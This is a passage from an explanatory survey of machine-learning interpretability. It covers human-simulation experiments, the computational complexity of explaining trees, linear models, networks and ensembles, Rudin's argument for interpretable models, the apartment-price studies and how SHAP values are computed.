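The networks also always had more operations than the logistic regressions. A logistic regression with eight inputs, the most in the study, needs eight multiplications and eight additions, fewer than the 42 operations of the two-input network above. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more operations from the effect of being a network. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that the operation count could be used instead of experiments on other types of model.

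Some later work has used such counts without testing people. *A Machine Learning Model Selection Considering Tradeoffs between Accuracy and Interpretability* (2022) shrank a network that recognises handwritten digits from 10,719 operations to 3,879, while losing 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and described this as a 64% improvement in interpretability. At five seconds per operation, a person would need about 15 hours to simulate the larger network and more than five to simulate the smaller one, which is too long in both cases to be a realistic way to understand a decision.

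The ranking of models also depends on what is counted. In that paper, a tree scores twice its depth plus one, and a linear model scores one for each multiplication and addition. The loan tree therefore scores 5 and the loan's linear model scores 3. By this score the linear model is easier, although Slack's participants did much better with trees than with weighted sums. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) instead counts a tree's nodes or a network's connections as the parameters that a prediction needs. The loan tree has five nodes and the loan network has five connections, so they score the same.

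Some operations are also harder for people than others. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked 334 people to estimate the outputs of mathematical formulas and describe how they behave. They used the answers to fit an equation that predicts a score out of 100, combining correctness with confidence. Adding one more constant to a formula lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points. Applying a function such as a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the function acts directly on the result of another such function. These figures are rough, because the equation accounted for only about half of the variation in scores, but a plain count of operations would give the extra addition and the nested sine the same weight.

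*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) takes a theoretical approach, comparing trees, linear models and networks by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them.

### Model type, format and data

The tree's advantage may come largely from its format. Following a branch takes a comparison between two numbers, whereas the worksheets for the logistic regression and the network required people to multiply decimals and copy the results, and a single mistake could reverse the answer. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each model together with its presentation. If the worksheets had filled in the products automatically, people would probably have made fewer mistakes with these two models, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

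The choice of datasets also affected the tree's lead, and a different mix could have made it larger or smaller. In the dataset without rotation, a tree needs only one question, while a logistic regression still needs the whole worksheet. The rotated data favoured the weighted sums, because a logistic regression can express a slanting boundary in one line, while a tree has to approximate it with many small steps. The trees had no depth limit.

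Meaningless inputs kept participants from relying on what they already knew, as did the aliens in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. But meaningful inputs help people catch mistakes. A bank clerk whose sums imply that extra debt helps an applicant will check them again. If the inputs were just called a and b, nobody could notice that the result was implausible. Experiments on housing and school predictions, which used meaningful inputs, found no advantage for interpretable models on some tasks.

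### Following the steps and grasping the reason

With the weights in the table, the network on the worksheet returns yes whenever a is 0 or more and no whenever a is −1 or less, for any b between −300 and 300. For whole numbers in that range, the 42 steps amount to checking whether a is negative. A participant could carry out every step correctly without discovering this, because the worksheet covers only one case at a time.

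The philosopher of science Henk de Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations", according to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Räz (2024) applies this idea to AI models in *ML interpretability* and finds that people understand trees and linear models in different ways. A given change in input has the same effect everywhere in a linear model, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions, and knowing how it behaves in one region doesn't show how it behaves in another. People therefore have to take in the whole division first, which is possible only when the tree is small.

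The "what if" question therefore tests something different for each model. People could answer it for a tree by following the diagram again with the new numbers, which fits their almost identical scores of 717 and 719. For a logistic regression, they could save work by reasoning from the weight of the changed input.

A yes-or-no answer may also overstate how well people understand logistic regression. The weights affect the total, which a curved formula then turns into a probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an input with a weight of 1.61. Raising that input by one unit takes one person's risk from 10% to about 36%, and another's from 25% to about 63%.

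Dervovic and colleagues tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners from their own company, JP Morgan. Participants saw the weights of small logistic regressions and of straight-line approximations of the same models, without knowing which was which. When asked to choose the approximate size of a change in the output, they most often answered "don't know" for the logistic regressions, and few answers were correct. For the straight-line versions, most answers were correct. The difference in accuracy was probably between 23 and 50 percentage points for the size of the change, but only 3 to 16 points for its direction. The sample was small and the researchers had designed the straight-line method themselves, but the participants had far more training than Slack's.

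Slack and colleagues did not ask participants to state a model's rule, so the scores do not show how many people found one. Some may have predicted decisions well without knowing the rule, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. Working through a single case can still be useful to someone who does not understand the rest of the model. Friedler and colleagues imagine a defence lawyer who checks that a client's risk score is correct, then tests whether it would change if the client were of another race.

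### From a few hidden units to billions of parameters

Many ordinary people can do the arithmetic of a small neural network. In the experiment, 60% of participants got the network's original decision right with a worksheet, close to the 64% for logistic regression. Today's models do much of the same kind of arithmetic, but on a scale that wouldn't fit on any worksheet.

The network on the screens has 25 parameters, counting weights and constants. A mid-sized language model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 31.7 billion and uses about 3.3 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about 105 years per token. Nobody can simulate a model this large by hand, even if its parameters are public, as they are for Kimi K3. That model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI,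 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can be downloaded by anyone, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in July.

The experiment's scores can't be extended to models of this size. People already scored near 50% on the "what if" question for a network with only a few hidden units, and they could hardly score lower on one a billion times larger. Slack's participants also had none of the post-hoc explanations people usually rely on for black boxes.

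## How hard it is to compute an explanation for each type of model

Explaining a decision can take far more operations than reaching it, because an explanation depends on what the model would have done with other inputs. Suppose a bank's model uses 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are 2^100 possible applicants, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Some questions about some models can be answered without checking every applicant, but for others nobody has found a shortcut, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

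In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Pablo Barceló and three colleagues use these differences to compare types of model. They study how the work of answering precise questions about a decision grows with the size of the model. If a question is fundamentally easier to answer for trees than for networks, they call trees more interpretable for that question.

### Three questions about one decision

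Suppose a bank approves anyone who has low debt and either a high income or a guarantor. If x1 stands for low debt, x2 for high income and x3 for a guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is "x1 and (x2 or x3)". An applicant with low debt, a high income and no guarantor is the input (1, 1, 0), and the bank approves her.

Barceló and colleagues studied three main questions:

- Minimum change required: what is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision? Here the answer is one, since she would be refused if she lost either her low debt or her high income.
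- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the others? Here it is {x1, x2}. Low debt is not enough by itself, because the bank refuses people with a low debt but neither a high income nor a guarantor.
- Count completions: if only some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With x1 fixed at 1, there are four completions, and the bank approves three of them.

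The answer to the minimum change question is a counterfactual explanation that alters as few facts as possible. A sufficient reason is strictly faithful, because every applicant who shares those facts gets the same decision. The share of completions, here 75%, equals the probability of approval only if every combination of the remaining facts is equally likely, which is rarely true of real applicants.

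### Results for trees, linear models and networks

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes. Those needed here are:

- P: a computer can always find the answer in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the power is 2, a model twice as large takes four times as long.
- NP-complete: a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes", such as a list of changes that should reverse the decision, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case.
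- coNP-complete: one counterexample is enough to prove a "no", but nobody knows a fast way to make sure that there are no counterexamples.
- Σ2p-complete: even checking a proposed "yes" can be a coNP-complete problem. The computer has to search through possible answers, and for each of them through possible counterexamples.
- #P-complete: the computer has to count all the solutions instead of finding one. Most researchers believe that this is harder still.

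To fit the questions into these classes, researchers usually give them a yes-or-no form, such as "can two changes reverse the decision?" Barceló and colleagues obtained these results, including one for the easier task of checking a sufficient reason that someone else has proposed:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
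| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ2p-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. The tree for the "two of three" loan rule checks for a guarantor in two places, while a diagram needs to check only once. Trees are a special case of these diagrams, so they are at least as easy to explain, but finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for both.

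### Why trees and linear models swap places

The rule "x1 and (x2 or x3)" can be written as a tree that asks about debt, then income, then a guarantor, and stops as soon as the answer is settled. To find the minimum change for the approved applicant, a computer starts at the bottom of the tree. For each question, it records the fewest facts about her that would have to change to get from there to a refusal. At the guarantor question the number is 0, because she has no guarantor. At the income question it is 1, because she would have to lose her high income. At the debt question, which is the top of the tree, it is also 1, so the minimum change is one fact. The computer handles each question once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

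Counting completions works the same way. Half of the completions that reach the guarantor question end in approval, so three quarters of those that reach the income question end in approval.

A linear model can express the same rule by adding up 2 × x1 + x2 + x3 and approving anyone who scores at least 3. To find the minimum sufficient reason, the computer fixes the applicant's facts one at a time, starting with the one that helps her most, and sets the rest to their least favorable values. With only her low debt fixed, her score could fall to 2, which means refusal. Once her high income is fixed too, her score cannot fall below 3, so these two facts are enough for approval.

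A tree has no such order of importance, because an input can matter a lot on one branch and not at all on another. The path through the tree always gives a sufficient reason, but it may be longer than necessary. Under the "two of three" rule, an applicant with low debt, a low income and a guarantor goes through all three questions in the tree, although low debt and a guarantor are enough for approval. For a large tree, finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs may mean trying a huge number of combinations.

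Counting is harder for linear models because every combination of inputs has its own total. Counting the totals that reach the threshold is as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. This is less serious than the table suggests, because if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a points system, a computer can tally how many combinations lead to each total. Barceló and colleagues also showed that a fast method can approximate the count for any linear classifier, but that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can do so for networks.

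So this approach does not rank either trees or linear models above the other, although Slack's participants clearly did better with trees. Some questions about trees are hard to answer. *ExplAIner* (2026) describes a formal language for asking questions about models and proves that, under a standard assumption, one such question about trees has no fast solution, even with the help of a device that solves NP problems instantly.

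### Why networks are harder

A neural network can compute any logical formula. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x + y − 1) gives 1 only when both are 1, and max(0, 1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Combining enough of these units gives a network that returns 1 only for inputs that satisfy a given formula. A fast method for finding the smallest input change that alters any network's output could then be used to determine quickly whether any formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

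A computer looking for a minimum sufficient reason has exponentially many sets of inputs to consider, and it has to rule out counterexamples for each set. For trees, only choosing between sets is hard, because the computer can check a set by looking at the end points that can still be reached when those inputs are fixed.

These results hold even for networks with a few layers, so the classes in the table are the same for shallow and deep networks. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. Their result depends on a further unproved assumption and on a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

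### Rule sets and ensembles

Rule sets are harder to explain than trees by this measure, though they look just as simple. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using a less demanding goal, which is to find a sufficient reason that stops being sufficient if any input is removed, but that need not be the smallest one. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both low debt and high income. For an applicant with all three, "low debt and high income" meets this goal, even though "guarantor" is a shorter reason.

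A computer can quickly find an irreducible reason of this kind for a tree, because every case reaches exactly one end point and the computer can check the end points one by one. For rule sets the problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a coNP-complete one, even if the number of conditions per rule is capped. This is because rules can overlap, and several together may guarantee a decision that none guarantees alone. The problem is manageable when there are few rules.

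Ordyniak and colleagues also found that computing an explanation for a tree is manageable when the explanation is short. If a bank's tree has 30 inputs and the bank wants a sufficient reason that uses at most three, there are 4,525 sets of inputs to check. With 100 inputs and a limit of ten, there are about 19 trillion.

Many practical systems are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, for example by majority vote. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that ensembles of trees or of linear models fall into the same complexity classes as networks for all four questions in the table. SHAP values, a kind of feature attribution, are also much harder to compute for an ensemble of trees than for one tree. Combining networks doesn't add this kind of difficulty, because a computer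 can quickly rewrite several networks as one larger network.

Ensembles stay hard to explain even when no model in them exceeds a fixed size. Reducing the number of models makes explanations easier to compute for ensembles of trees, but not for ensembles of linear models. Three trees with 20 end points each have at most 8,000 combinations of end points, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred such trees have up to 20^100 combinations, a number with 131 digits. The minimum sufficient reason is hard to compute even with few trees, because it is already hard for a single tree.

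The smallest change that would alter a decision can be hard to find even when the decision combines only two linear models. Suppose an applicant needs approval from both models, and one requires certain amounts to add up to at least 1,000 while the other requires them to add up to at most 1,000. The total must then be exactly 1,000, and choosing amounts from a list to reach an exact total is an NP-complete problem.

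Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Their advice is based on how hard the explanations are to compute. But Piltaver and colleagues found that people took longer to answer questions about deeper parts of a tree, so deeper trees could be harder for customers or clerks to follow.

### Explaining all decisions at once

A sufficient reason can also be global, meaning a set of inputs whose values always determine the model's decision, whatever those values are. For "x1 and (x2 or x3)", the set has to include all three inputs, because each affects the decision for some applicant. If the bank also recorded the day of the week but its model ignored it, the day would not be in the set.

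One might expect a statement about every decision to be harder to compute than a statement about one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that this is true of linear models but that the opposite is true of decision diagrams and networks:

| Minimum sufficient reason | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one decision | NP-complete | P | Σ2p-complete |
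| For all decisions | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A single decision can have exponentially many irreducible sufficient reasons, and the computer has to find the smallest. Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one irreducible global reason, which consists of exactly the inputs that can affect its decisions. The computer can therefore find this reason by starting with all the inputs and dropping the irrelevant ones in any order. Checking whether an input is irrelevant is fast for a decision diagram or a decision tree.

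Linear models lose their advantage because an input's weight does not show whether the input ever affects a decision. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and a model approves if 4 × x1 + 4 × x2 + x3 is at least 4. Although x3 has a weight of 1, it never changes a decision, because the other two inputs total 0, 4 or 8, and adding 1 never raises a total from below 4 to 4 or more. With many inputs, finding out whether one with a small weight can ever change a decision means searching for a combination of the others whose total falls just short of the threshold.

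A global reason of this kind is not useful when every input affects the decision for at least one possible applicant, because the reason is then the full list of inputs.

### Networks designed to be easier to explain

Some networks avoid part of the difficulty by design. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input and adds up the networks' outputs. Each input's effect can follow any curve, but it does not depend on the other inputs. The loan network with units h1 and h2 is not additive, because h1 combines income and debt.

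*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find minimum sufficient reasons. The method calculates how far each input could push the score towards the opposite decision, sorts the inputs by this amount, and searches for the point in the list where the guarantee starts to hold. It relies on a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. The guarantee is narrower than in the theory above because it covers only small changes to the remaining inputs.

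On a credit dataset, the new method's explanations had 3.8 inputs on average and took 133 seconds each. The usual method, which tries to remove inputs one at a time in a fixed order, left 12.4 inputs on average and took 474 seconds. Trying them in a better order also reduced the average to 3.8 inputs, but took 408 seconds. On another lending dataset, the new method's explanations averaged 5.6 inputs, compared with 15.6 for removal in a fixed order, but took about twice as long to compute.

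People usually interpret additive models by looking at a curve for each input, drawn from sample points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier's proofs with 1,000 sample points, explanations on the credit data took only five seconds each, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of them as sufficient. The samples can miss a narrow dip in a curve that would reverse the decision.

Additive models can be less accurate, because in many tasks the effect of one input depends on another. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows inputs to interact in groups of limited size and proves that finding the minimum sufficient reason then becomes as hard as it is for networks in general. It stays manageable if the interactions divide the inputs into small, separate clusters. On a German credit dataset, the paper's explanations for such models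 used 31% of the inputs on average, compared with 55% and 66% for two versions of one-at-a-time removal. Its method took about three and a half minutes per explanation, while the other two took 27 and 51 minutes.

These are small models of tabular data. Verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced networks, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Hard in the worst case

Nearly all of these comparisons assume that P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If they were equal, every problem in the first three rows of the table for trees, linear models and networks would be in P.

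A hardness result also concerns the worst case. It means that no fast method works for every network, but some networks may still be easy to explain. For the loan network, a few lines of algebra were enough to find the debt at which the bank would approve. Model size matters too, since a computer can try all eight possible inputs to "x1 and (x2 or x3)", whatever type of model computes it.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results on how hard counterfactuals are to compute and examines whether nearly optimal ones are easier to find. It scores each counterfactual by how much it changes the input and how far the output remains from the desired one. For networks with one hidden layer, it proves that no fast method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best, unless P equals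 NP. The same is true of models that average decision trees and models that copy the decisions of the most similar past cases.

Counterfactuals can still be useful. Existing programs look for a good one without guaranteeing that it is the best, and Artelt and colleagues suggest that a reasonable counterfactual is often enough. A refused applicant can act on advice that works even if a slightly smaller change would also have worked. Artelt and colleagues also point out that most of the theory assumes yes-or-no or categorical inputs, so much less is known about quantities such as income and debt.

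Finding a realistic change that would alter a model's decision can be harder than finding the smallest one. For a linear classifier, finding the smallest change is in P. If the changed case must also be plausible, and a second neural network is used to measure plausibility, the problem becomes NP-complete, partly because of that second network.

### Guaranteed explanations that are too long

An explanation can be quick to compute and still be of little use. Suppose a linear model approves applicants who meet at least 51 of 100 conditions. A minimum sufficient reason is easy to find, but for every approved applicant it contains 51 conditions. Barceló and colleagues did not present their measure as a definition of what people find interpretable.

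*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey of explanations with mathematical guarantees, acknowledges that they can be much larger than a human decision-maker can understand. Finding the smallest one often takes too much computation to be realistic, according to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022). Both papers favour weaker guarantees that allow some exceptions. For example, if the bank accepts a guarantee of 75%, "you have a low debt" is enough to explain why the applicant with the input (1, 1, 0) was approved, assuming that all completions are equally likely.

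Shorter explanations of this kind can be harder to find. Adding a fact to an explanation can weaken a partial guarantee, though it never weakens a full one. For example, fixing her low debt gives approval in 75% of completions, but also fixing the fact that she has no guarantor lowers this to 50%, because approval then depends entirely on her income. A method that removes one fact at a time can therefore stop too early and leave unnecessary facts in the explanation. For this reason, finding even an irreducible explanation with a partial guarantee is NP-hard for a decision tree, whereas finding one with a full guarantee takes polynomial time.

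Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the problem disappears when the guarantee is an average over all cases. In the example, the decision about an applicant matches the decision about a random applicant with the same debt status 81% of the time on average. Adding the guarantor raises this average to 87.5%, and extra facts never lower it. A computer can then find an irreducible set quickly for trees if the inputs are independent, and for any model, including a network, if the average covers only the cases in a given dataset. An auditor can learn from such a set which inputs mostly settle the bank's decisions, but it may not explain the decision about a particular applicant.

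## Interpretable models compared with black boxes in housing and school predictions

A bank that finds its neural network hard to explain could use a small decision tree or a linear model instead. This makes sense if the simpler model is about as accurate and if clerks and customers understand it better. Researchers disagree about whether simpler models are as accurate, and experiments on housing and school predictions have raised doubts about whether people understand them better.

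### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

One of her main objections is that an explanation simpler than the black box cannot be fully faithful to it. If a surrogate model matches 90% of a black box's decisions, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell whether his own case is among them.

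A surrogate can also match the decisions while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of another arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race. If COMPAS uses them in a way a linear model cannot copy, adding race can improve the linear model's fit even though COMPAS doesn't use race.

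COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. Rudin contrasted it with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
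3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reported that they were about as accurate as COMPAS. That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin thought COMPAS would count as interpretable if the company published the formula.

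She suggested a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Many researchers have assumed that models people can understand must be less accurate. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex even for experts to follow, which creates a "tension between accuracy and interpretability".

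Rudin called the idea of an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth. She criticised a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The chart has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or age, and she accepted that deep learning has brought large gains in image recognition.

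Rudin also argued that interpretability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

Later comparisons suggest that the loss depends on the dataset and on the interpretable model. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for seven datasets. On one, a logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees, scored 0.716. On another, the logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932. Across the seven datasets, the better of these two interpretable models trailed XGBoost by between 0.015 and 0.19. The paper's own neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable, beat XGBoost or came within 0.02 of it on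 six of the seven.

Other newer models have narrowed the gap. Zschech and four colleagues compared five kinds of additive model, which draw a separate curve for each input, with six standard models. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts a large pre-trained network so that it predicts each new case from a weighted average of known cases. On 55 datasets, its versions were right 82.8% to 82.9% of the time, against 83.3% for the best version of the original network. But "interpretable" means less here than in Rudin's three rules, because although a user can see which known cases counted towards a prediction, a network still calculates how similar the cases are.

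Small models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer. Rudin had acknowledged this problem but thought the extra computing time was worth it when a flawed model could do serious harm.

A simple model can also give a misleading picture of the world. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When the effect of body mass index was curved, a linear model also gave weight to irrelevant measurements. Someone reading the weights would learn what the model used, but might wrongly conclude that those measurements affected health.

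### Apartment prices with the model shown or hidden

Rudin's argument assumes that people benefit from seeing how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. The model was always a linear regression, but some people saw a version that used all eight facts and others a version that used only two. The two-feature version was:

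price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some people saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave nearly the same price, and rounded the predictions so that everyone saw the same figure. The "black box" was a simple model with its numbers hidden, so the experiment tested the effect of showing the numbers, not of using a different type of model.

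The first experiment had 1,250 participants, divided into these groups:

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | 248 people | 247 people |
| Numbers hidden | 247 people | 256 people |

Another 252 people had no model. The others practised on ten apartments. For each of 12 new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

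Showing people a model's numbers helped them predict its output, a task called forward simulation, only when there were few numbers to read. People who saw the two-feature model's numbers did best, while those who saw the numbers for all eight features did worse than even the people who saw none.

Being better able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use the model better. On the ten ordinary apartments, people would have made smaller errors by copying the model's predictions. But those who could see the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though they reported slightly more confidence in their model.

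The last two apartments tested whether people noticed large errors. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, far too much for a small apartment with a strange layout. People who could see the model's numbers corrected this price less than people who could not. For the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the size of the corrections did not differ significantly between the groups.

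The next three experiments examined why:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing the numbers on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to the American average | People again corrected the three-bathroom apartment less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the people saw a warning about unusual layouts | People corrected less without the warning; no significant effect with it |

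Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. This fits the fourth experiment, in which a warning that drew attention to the layout removed the difference. In the first two experiments, people also guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own price, and those who guessed well may have stayed close to that high figure.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and changes to $900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one, whether or not the researchers described the hidden model as a human expert.

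The participants were lay people, and professional valuers might have noticed the extra bathrooms anyway. The researchers found the unusual cases by reading the model's numbers, which showed how much it overvalued bathrooms. Visible numbers can therefore help people looking for faults in a model, even if they distract people pricing a single apartment.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, also found a gap between predicting an AI's decisions and using the AI well. A simulated AI judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. It explained its decisions either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions and got 64% right with either type of explanation.

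In the other experiment, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time if the explanations showed similar meals, but only 48% if they showed ingredients. Yet most said they trusted the AI more when it showed ingredients. Testing only forward simulation would have missed the difference, and asking only about trust would have favored the worse explanation. The group was small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

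### SHAP values

People who keep a black box often use feature attribution to explain its output. One of the most popular methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

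Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. Its average output depends on what it "knows" about her:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 |
| debt only | 0.5 |
| income only | 0.3 |
| both | 0.9 |

If her debt comes first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.3. If it comes after her income, it raises the output from 0.3 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.6. SHAP averages the two contributions, so debt gets 0.45. Income adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so it gets 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.7, the difference between the average output of 0.2 and her output of 0.9.

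With n features, the score for feature i is:

score(i) = sum over every set S of other features of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. With two features, the fraction is always one half.

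Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this one has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the average output add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

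Even with these properties, the scores do not fully describe the model. In the example, debt and income together raise the output by 0.3 more than their separate effects combined, and SHAP splits this extra amount equally between them. Someone who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 cannot tell that debt matters more when income is known. Lundberg and colleagues later added separate scores for such interactions. Rudin argued that many so-called explanations are summaries of a model's predictions, and that people should call them summaries.

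For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the feature's value minus its average. The linear loan model scored the refused woman at 0.1 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 6, which gives an average score of 1.6. The SHAP value is then 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1 for her income and −0.4 × (10 − 6) = −1.6 for her debt. Income added 3 to her score in the direct calculation, but its SHAP value is negative because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, who has a higher income.

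The scores also depend on how SHAP fills in an unknown feature. One version fills in an unknown income with the incomes of random applicants. Another uses only the incomes of applicants with the same debt, who may tend to earn less than other applicants. In that version, income can get a score even if the model ignores it, because it gives information about debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two main settings of Tree SHAP, the standard program for tree models, give different scores whenever features are correlated.

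### Which models allow exact SHAP values

The formula covers every set of features, so 30 features already require over a billion sets. Some types of model allow a shortcut. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, summarised where shortcuts exist for the version that fills in random values:

| Model | Fast exact method? |
|---|---|
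| Linear regression | yes |
| Decision tree | yes |
| Ensemble of trees that adds up numbers | yes |
| Ensemble of trees that takes a majority vote | no |
| Neural network | no |

"No" means that, under standard assumptions, no fast method works for every model of that type. SHAP values are easy to compute for ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, because a computer can calculate each tree's SHAP values separately and then add them. This does not work for a majority vote, in which the effect of one tree depends on how the others vote.

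For a thousand trees with 32 end points each and a depth of five, Tree SHAP takes on the order of 1,000 × 32 × 5² = 800,000 steps. The version that uses only similar applicants is harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues report that it is NP-hard even for one tree or a linear regression when the averages come from a real dataset.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) found a fast way to compute SHAP values for networks with two-valued units if their width and number of connections both stay within fixed limits. Limiting only the number of layers was not enough.

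For other black boxes, people usually estimate SHAP values from a sample of feature sets, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes. The estimates vary from sample to sample, and precise ones can take a long time to compute. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates for their kidney patient dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time, or more than three years if they included interactions between features.

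### School grades and house prices

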